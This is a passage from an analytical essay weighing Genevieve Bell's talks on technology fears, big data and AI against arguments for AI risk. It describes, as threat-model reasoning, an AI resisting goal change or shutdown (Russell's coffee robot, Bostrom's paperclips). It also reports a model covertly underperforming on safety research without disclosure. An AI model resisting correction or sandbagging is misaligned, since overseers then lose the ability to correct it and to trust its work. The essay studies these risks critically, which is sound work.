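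The fascination with radium lasted longer than Bell told the EPIC audience. She said it ended after about 15 years, when people discovered that radium was deadly. Newspapers widely covered the case of a group of dial painters, who won a settlement from their employer in 1928, yet a company went on selling radium water as a tonic. Eben Byers, an American industrialist who drank large amounts of it, died in 1932.

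Bell told the story to show that wonder and disaster tend to alternate. It also counts against her remedy of designing for wonder, because people would have been better off with more fear of radium and less wonder. Designing for wonder makes sense when people wrongly fear a safe technology, but it makes the danger harder to notice when the technology is dangerous. Designers therefore need to know whether a technology is dangerous before they take her advice.

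Bell's later remarks are also in tension with this. By 2020 she was telling Seriously Social that technology works best when it is invisible, but that people then stop asking who profits from it, whether it is sustainable and what happens when it breaks. An AI system that feels like magic, in her sense of being unseen and unexplained, would have this drawback.

### An argument that does not need a monster

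The physicist Stephen Hawking was probably the most famous person warning about AI while Bell was giving these talks. At the opening of a research centre in Cambridge in October 2016, he said that powerful AI would be "either the best, or the worst thing, ever to happen to humanity", and that nobody yet knew which (Hawking, 2016, *LCFI Launch*).

Near the start of the speech, Hawking said that intelligence is central to what it means to be human. This is the idea Bell traced to Descartes and blamed for the fear of thinking machines, so it would be easy to treat Hawking as another example of her theory. But his warning does not depend on that sentence. With some help from other writers, the argument goes like this:

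1. Computers can in principle do whatever a brain can do, and could therefore exceed human intelligence.
2. Researchers are making rapid progress towards such machines, with enormous sums of money behind them.
3. A machine of this kind might pursue a goal that conflicts with what people want.
4. Whatever its goal, it would usually have a reason to stop people from changing the goal or switching it off.
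5. If it were capable enough, people would be unable to stop it.

Premises 1 to 3 are in Hawking's speech. He talked about AI developing "a will of its own", which does sound like Mary Shelley's creature. The year before, he had said more plainly that people must make sure computers have "goals aligned with ours", as quoted in BioEdge's *Brace yourself, humanity!* (2015). He also thought machines could redesign themselves far faster than biological evolution works, according to Fortune's *Forget the naysayers robots pose no threat to humanity these experts say* (2015). If he was right, people might have little time to correct a mistake.

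The computer scientist Stuart Russell has a simple example for premise 4. A robot whose only goal is to fetch coffee has a reason to avoid being switched off, because it can't fetch the coffee if it is switched off. The philosopher Nick Bostrom imagined a machine told to make as many paper clips as possible, which kills everyone because people are in the way. Neither example requires the machine to hate anyone or to be alive.

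People can reasonably doubt any of these premises. Developers might find and fix a bad goal during testing, or AI systems might never pursue one goal so single-mindedly. Whether people could stop a dangerous system depends partly on how much they have already handed over to it. These questions are about how the machines work and how people use them, so we cannot answer them by studying the history of automata.

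The historian Jill Lepore brought up the paper-clip story in an interview with Scientific American and said that the science fiction writer Ted Chiang "had it right" about such tales. Chiang has argued that when technology executives imagine a machine that destroys everything in pursuit of one goal, they are imagining something much like their own companies. This may well explain the story's appeal. But if companies do behave like this, they are evidence that a powerful system with a badly chosen goal can do great harm without malice, which is what Bostrom's example was meant to show.

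Bell's view that builders shape what AI becomes needs a similar qualification. She told Engadget that the people designing AI "will build into it assumptions about how the world will be". They surely do, but not everything in an AI system is there by design. OpenAI reported in *Covert underperformance on safety research tasks* (2026) that one of its models had done worse work on some safety research without disclosing it, for reasons the company could not fully explain. This is far less serious than killing someone, but it is the kind of gap between intention and behaviour that premise 3 is about.

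Some of the people building AI now give numerical estimates of its danger. In September 2026 Evan Hubinger, a safety researcher at the AI company Anthropic, estimated the chance of AI killing everyone within ten years at more than 10%. The Center for AI Safety's *AISN #81* (2026) adds that he considered current models low-risk. Open Humanities' *It's the End of the World as We Know It* (2026) reported that the Nobel laureate Geoffrey Hinton said the estimate was not unreasonable. The newsletter also raised the question of whether the warnings were hype, since Anthropic and OpenAI were both preparing to go public.

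This argument also judges a claim by its origin, this time a commercial motive rather than an old story. A motive is a good reason to check a claim more carefully, but it does not make the claim false. Hubinger's figure deserves some weight because he works on the problem, but it is a personal judgement rather than a measurement and should not be treated as precise.

### What Bell can say in reply

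Bell told Engadget that people too often dismiss fears of technology "without acknowledging that they are based in a little bit of truth". Her example was the car, which had been around for 70 or 80 years before manufacturers built in safety equipment. She never said AI was safe, and she wanted developers to stop telling worried people that they had watched too many Terminator films and instead explain what guardrails they were putting in place and which questions were still open.

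This is better advice than designing for wonder, because it is worth following whether or not the fear is justified. The car comparison may understate the danger. People could take decades to add seat belts because cars could not resist the change, and plenty of people survived to learn from each crash. If the argument about conflicting goals is right, the guardrails on AI have to work before the worst accident happens.

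Bell's other good reply, which she gave to Splinter, is that new technology always redistributes power, capital, knowledge and skills. Splinter's article noted that many general fears of technology had proved correct even where the specific ones were wrong. Steam engines, for example, caused pollution, and radio spread propaganda. *Is Avoiding Extinction from AI Really an Urgent Priority?* (Lazar, Howard and Narayanan, 2023) similarly concludes that the history of technology suggests the greatest risks come from the people who control it.

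The history supports worrying about those people. It is weaker evidence that the technology itself will be harmless, because steam engines and radios did not choose their own steps towards a goal. The two worries are also compatible. Hawking listed "new ways for the few to oppress the many" alongside machines with conflicting goals, and a company racing its rivals for power is more likely to release a system it does not understand.

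By 2023, Bell was running the Australian National University's School of Cybernetics. She told Gibb (2023), in *The Cyberneticist*, about a recent meeting where "very smart people" had told her that robots were inevitably going to kill everyone. Bell answered that people had grown up with science fiction in which computers understand us and then kill us, so the new technology felt both uncanny and familiar. She said the stories were a way of acting out anxieties and were about "what might happen, not what was going to happen".

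That is a good answer to anyone who thinks extinction is inevitable, but it doesn't answer Hawking, who said nobody knew how things would turn out, or Hubinger, whose 10% risk estimate is also a claim about what might happen.

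## Big data, algorithms and the questions social scientists would ask

In October 2011, Bell asked technology executives at the Web 2.0 Summit in San Francisco to imagine data as a person. Her talk, "The Secret Life of Data", described this person, and she wondered what would happen if people designed for data as if it were alive. KDnuggets' *If Data Were a Person* (2011) counted eight statements about the imagined person. The examples below come mostly from VentureBeat's report of the talk. Bell gave few direct instructions, so the advice is partly interpretation.

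| Bell's statement | Explanation or example | Advice for designers |
|---|---|---|
| Data keeps it real | Some objects need to stay physical | Don't digitise things just because you can |
| Data loves a good relationship | Traders in India download content and resell it cheaply in shops | Don't assume that one account is one person |
| Data has a country | Knives and chainsaws in a car suggest a serial killer to Americans and a volunteer firefighter to Australians | Record where data came from |
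| Data is feral | It gets out of the place where people put it | Plan for leaks and unexpected uses |
| Data has responsibilities | People's lives can depend on it | Check it hardest where a mistake would hurt someone |
| Data likes to look good | People lie in their dating profiles | Don't take what people say about themselves at face value |
| Data doesn't last forever | In some cases it shouldn't | Decide when to delete it |
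| There is always new data | Collections keep growing | Don't treat a collection as complete |

The Indian traders are the best example. On the network, each trader looks like one person who consumes a huge amount of content, but is really supplying many people who could not otherwise afford it. A company that inferred a trader's tastes from those downloads would get them completely wrong.

Treating data as a person hides the real people involved. When data leaks from a company, somebody has copied it, sold it or failed to protect it. In *Data is not the new oil with Genevieve Bell*, a later podcast with the Sydney academics Sandra Peter and Kai Riemer, Bell conceded that data doesn't want anything. She still preferred her metaphor to the popular one of data as oil, which makes data sound like a commodity and lets people forget that it came from somewhere.

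Bell adapted the talk to her audience. In June 2013 she gave artists in Sydney a version with ten statements and warned them that "priests and alchemists", mostly from technical backgrounds, were interpreting big data, as Priest reported in *Data lives*. Five months later she gave the opening keynote at a supercomputing conference in the United States. In her abstract for the keynote, *The Secret Life of Data* (Bell, 2013), she promised "hidden value" and "astonishing potential".

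### The Domesday Book as big data

Bell began her supercomputing keynote with the Domesday Book, William the Conqueror's survey of England in 1086, according to insideHPC's *Intel’s Genevieve Bell Keynotes SC13* (2014). By 2015 she had developed this into an analogy that compared the survey to facts, the written roll to algorithms, and the judgement to analytics, meaning drawing conclusions from data.

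William's commissioners asked who had held each piece of land before the Norman conquest, who held it now and what it was worth. Clerks condensed the answers into a standard written record. People later named the book after the Day of Judgement because nobody could appeal against its contents.

In her talks and writing, Bell asks where facts came from, whose world they describe and what they leave out. The Domesday Book, for example, leaves out London and most of the far north of England, and it mainly counts heads of households, so it doesn't give a direct count of the population. Bell also asks which parts of reality algorithms exclude and why, and who gets to interpret the results of analytics.

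The comparison works better for the first and last stages than for the middle. William wanted to know what he could tax, and the people in the survey had little say in how he used the information. But his clerks in 1086 only arranged facts already collected into a written roll, while an algorithm can use facts about some people to guess about someone who was never surveyed. That is one of the main reasons people worry about big data.

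Bell also used this history to argue against the idea, put forward by the editor Chris Anderson in *Wired* in 2008, that enough data makes theory unnecessary. Her chapter "The Secret Life of Big Data" appeared in a 2015 book that, according to its co-editor Bill Maurer (2015), grew out of activities at the Intel Science and Technology Center. Vom Lehn's (2016) review of the book, *Data, now bigger and better!*, summarised her view that the enthusiasm for big data revived a nineteenth-century faith in facts that social scientists had spent a century criticising. Data represents reality, but the people who decide what to collect affect how it is represented.

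Bell told Peter and Riemer that a New York banker had insisted to her, in about 2009, that more data equals more truth. She answered that it "just equals bigger storage bills". As an example, she said that Nielsen, the American television ratings company, had turned down the chance to collect viewing data from set-top boxes in real time because it could already predict what a household would watch with about 95% accuracy. This shows only that more data can be useless for a particular purpose, and Nielsen's predictions depended on having plenty of data to begin with.

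### Feral data

In Australia, people use "feral" for domestic or introduced animals that have gone wild, such as camels, cats and rabbits. In 2008, Bell said the internet was "going feral" as it spread from the PC to other devices (Hess, 2008, *Web 2.0 Expo NY*). She later applied the word to data, and took @feraldata as her Twitter name. She told Peter and Riemer that feral data wants to "jump the fence like the bunnies". It escapes the setting in which people collected it and has effects nobody planned.

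The comparison is better than it first appears, because Australia's rabbits spread as a result of a human decision. A landowner called Thomas Austin released some in Victoria in 1859 so that he could hunt them, and they went on to colonise most of the continent, which he hadn't intended.

Bell's listeners understood the term in different ways. KDnuggets explained it as "some things want to remain wild", while an attendee, in the notes *Web 2.0 Summit* (2011), took it to be about privacy and security. A designer would need to know which problem to prevent, because a leak, a new use for old records and resistance to digitisation are quite different.

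At a government technology conference in Canberra in 2017, Bell gave two examples of data with unplanned effects, according to CIO's *Creepy algorithms make humans anxious warns leading anthropologist*. In one study, researchers gave dairy cows electronic tags that let them start an automatic milking machine themselves. Farmers usually milked twice a day, but the cows went to the machine far more often. Bell said people suddenly had to think about "what cows want", which made them uncomfortable.

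It is less clear that the cows revealed what they want. Milking robots usually give cows feed, so a visit may only show that a cow is hungry. *Re-capturing bovine life*, a study of robotic dairies, disputes the claim that the robots free cows and argues that farms train and manipulate the cows to suit the system. The cow data also never left the farm, so it meets only half of the definition of feral data.

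Bell's other example, from an Intel study of household water use, is more convincing. One member of a couple saw from the data that the other had taken a shower in the early evening after a business meeting, and became suspicious. The water records had become evidence about the relationship without anyone hacking them or sending them to another company, so a check for security leaks would miss this kind of effect.

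### Algorithms that look backwards

In her 2014 Sydney talk, Bell said of algorithms that "they all look backwards". Programs that recommend films or shops offer more of the same, based on what people have already done. She found it unnerving to imagine a world in which people never get to reinvent themselves. By 2017 she had extended the argument to AI in general, arguing that because data is always about the past, algorithms trained on it repeat the past, including the parts people would like to change.

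She added that many things never become data, and that a dataset is only as good as the question somebody asked to produce it. Her example was the wall of a shearing shed in South Australia, where families had painted their names for a century. Google's photo recognition software labelled the wall graffiti, but local people can see the war in the names that disappear and the drought of the 1970s in the smaller number of names.

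Data is by definition about the past, but that doesn't mean a system using it can only repeat the past. Bell allowed one exception, the weather. In the 1880s Charles Todd, who built Australia's overland telegraph, used its stations to collect weather readings and found that the weather on one side of South Australia would reach the other a few hours later. Past data also helps to predict anything else that follows a reasonably stable pattern.

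Training on old material doesn't prevent a system from producing something new, either. In March 2016 the Go program AlphaGo, which had learned from human games and then from playing against itself, beat the champion Lee Sedol with the help of a move that experts at first took for a mistake. A stronger example came in November 2026, when the Lean and Mathlib communities, who maintain software for checking mathematics by computer, certified a proof of the Riemann hypothesis as correct in *Lean verification of the Riemann Hypothesis* (2026). Levent Alpöge, a mathematician at Anthropic, had found the proof with the company's AI, Claude, according to Understanding AI's *An Anthropic mathematician just solved math's most famous problem* (2026). Mathematicians had wanted a proof of this conjecture about prime numbers since 1859, so the proof was obviously not in the training data.

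Bell's claim is therefore wrong about AI in general, but much of it holds for recommendations. A mathematical proof is right or wrong whatever people have said before, so a system can try unfamiliar ideas and find out which ones work. There is no such test for a film recommendation. The company mostly learns whether people watched the film, and it can easily end up serving their habits. Even here, the past can offer more surprises than Bell suggested, since a film that other viewers know well may be completely new to me, though somebody has to decide to offer it.

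If a company can predict viewing with 95% accuracy, as in Bell's Nielsen story, people do not seem to tire of the familiar very often. Bell told the Canberra conference that people dislike having their choices "prescribed by their past" because they want to imagine they are more interesting than that, but by her own figures many are not. She could reply that people change in the other 5%, and that a system built around the 95% makes change harder.

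The part of the claim about social norms has held up best. Reuters reported in 2018 that Amazon had abandoned an experimental hiring tool trained on ten years of applications, most of them from men. The tool unfairly marked down CVs that contained the word "women's" because it had learned a real pattern in those past applications.

### Five missing things

Bell told O'Reilly in 2016 that five things were missing from the conversation about AI:

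1. **History.** AI came out of particular concerns in the 1950s, which people had since forgotten.
2. **Other disciplines.** She wanted philosophers, psychologists, poets, politicians and art critics involved, so that technologists were not just talking to each other about speed.
3. **Critique of algorithms.** People needed ways to ask what goes into a system they can't see inside, and how it weighs one piece of data against another.
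4. **Theory about people.** Machine learning looks for what is normal, and feminist, Marxist, queer and critical race theory all study who gets to count as normal.
5. **Unfamiliar comparisons.** People have trained carrier pigeons, sheepdogs and bomb-sniffing dogs to do tasks for them, which might make machine learning look different.

The second item is the hardest to carry out, though it is the easiest to agree with. Bell admitted to Engadget that teams of similar people are easier to manage because there is less tension. She thought the extra debate in a mixed team was worth it, but she did not say whose view should prevail when the poet and the engineer disagree.

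Her fourth item led to her most practical proposal: "what if we started with the outliers rather than the center". A system that is right 95% of the time could be wrong for everyone now and then, or wrong every time for the same 5% of people. Joy Buolamwini and Timnit Gebru found something close to the second case in *Gender Shades* (2018), a test of three commercial programs that guessed a person's sex from a photograph. The error rate was at most 0.8% for lighter-skinned men and reached 34.7% for darker-skinned women. Developers who had started with darker-skinned women would have found the problem much sooner.

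Starting with outliers is a very good rule for deciding what to test, but it can't be a rule for everything. Some unusual data points are errors, and a system that handles rare cases well may do worse on common ones.

In the early 1900s, a German horse called Clever Hans seemed to do arithmetic by tapping a hoof, until the psychologist Oskar Pfungst showed that the horse was responding to small movements by the people asking the questions. Machine learning researchers still use the horse's name for systems that give correct answers by relying on irrelevant cues.

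### Interviewing an AI

Bell combined several of these ideas in a keynote in New York on 26 September 2016. O'Reilly notes that Intel sponsored it. Boing Boing's *An ethnographic interview with an AI* (2016) describes her method as surprisingly useful. The details here come from a longer version, *Artificial Intelligence: Making a Human Connection*, which she gave in Sydney in 2017 after leaving Intel's full-time staff for Canberra.

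An ethnographer can't easily spend time with an AI, so Bell turned to the anthropologist James Spradley's 1979 book on interviewing. Spradley proposed three kinds of question. Descriptive questions ask people to describe their world in their own words, structural questions explore how they organise it, and contrast questions explore differences, mostly those people see between things in their own world. Bell interpreted contrast questions quite loosely, as asking people why they are not like somebody else.

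For her descriptive questions, Bell asked what AI's name was and who had raised it. She said that "artificial" was a compliment in the 1950s, when it suggested something tidy and scientific, and that "intelligence" left out emotion. For her structural questions, she asked about AI's ancestry, which included *Frankenstein* and Vaucanson's duck, and how it spent its day. In 2017 it was mostly inside phones, sorting news, maps and possible dates.

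Bell asked what an AI would dream about and whether it could create or only automate. She also borrowed an idea from feminist theory about words that carry hidden assumptions. People say "female astronaut" because they assume that an astronaut is a man. Bell tried putting "Australian" in front of "AI", which led her to the example of kangaroos. She said Volvo had modelled roadside animals on caribou, so its self-driving cars ran into kangaroos. Volvo's engineers gave a less dramatic account, saying that hopping confused the system's estimate of how far away the animal was and that they were in Australia to fix this.

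The method's obvious weakness is that the AI never answers, so Bell answered her own questions. A person in an ethnographic interview can surprise the researcher or correct a mistake, but nothing in this interview could correct Bell's history.

### Dartmouth and cybernetics

Bell said that the researchers who launched AI at Dartmouth College in 1956 took their theory of the mind from B. F. Skinner, an American psychologist who trained rats and pigeons with rewards. That history needs correcting, because Skinner explained behaviour without describing what happens inside the head, which is what the Dartmouth researchers wanted to program. The best-known program there, by Allen Newell and Herbert Simon, proved theorems by searching through possible steps. They later helped end the dominance of Skinner's approach in psychology. Bell's claim does have some support, since Marvin Minsky, one of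 the organisers, had built a machine in 1951 that learned its way through a simulated maze by reward.

She also said that the mathematician John von Neumann organised the meeting from the background. The organisers were Minsky, John McCarthy, Claude Shannon and Nathaniel Rochester, and von Neumann was by then seriously ill with cancer.

Cybernetics, the study of control and communication in animals and machines, was discussed at the Macy conferences, a series of meetings in New York from 1946 to 1953. Bell said that it dealt with the relationship between people and machines, but that talk of social engineering began to sound too much like socialism and the conversation "gets shut down". By her account, AI then took its place, without any of the same people.

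Some of the same people were at Dartmouth. Shannon had been a guest at the Macy conferences, and Warren McCulloch, who chaired them, visited. Politics may have played some part, since the FBI kept a file on Norbert Wiener, the founder of cybernetics, who refused to do military research after the war. But nobody shut the field down in the 1950s. A cybernetics laboratory opened at the University of Illinois in 1958 and ran into the 1970s, partly on military money.

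McCarthy, who coined the term "artificial intelligence", later said he chose it to escape the association with cybernetics, so that he would not have to accept Wiener as a guru or argue with him. Bell was right that the name is worth asking about, and his explanation supports her broader point that the people who named AI deliberately left something out.

Her mistake about Skinner is also less damaging today than it was in 2017, because his work is quite a good guide to current AI, though a poor one to AI in 1956. Reinforcement learning, in which a program adjusts its behaviour to earn rewards, drew heavily on research into animal learning, and companies now use it to train the models behind chatbots.

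### What the questions would change

Bell's contrast question would probably change a real system more than her other questions. A team that asks where its car would be out of place can include kangaroos in its tests before the car goes to Australia. Asking where the data came from would have given Amazon a reason to doubt its hiring tool before training it, because the company knew who had been applying. Asking what "artificial" means would change much less. It might alter what a team thinks it is building, but the team still wouldn't know what to do differently.

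Another of Bell's questions from 2017 has become more important. She imagined a conference's software agent negotiating with the venue's agent over the price of coffee, and asked when the organiser would get to see how his agent had been trained and how it made decisions. To answer that, developers would have to keep records an ordinary person could follow, and let that person stop the agent before it agreed to anything expensive. Engineers could start work on both of these design requirements.

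Whether they do depends on who has the authority to insist, as the keyboard on the first Google TV box showed.
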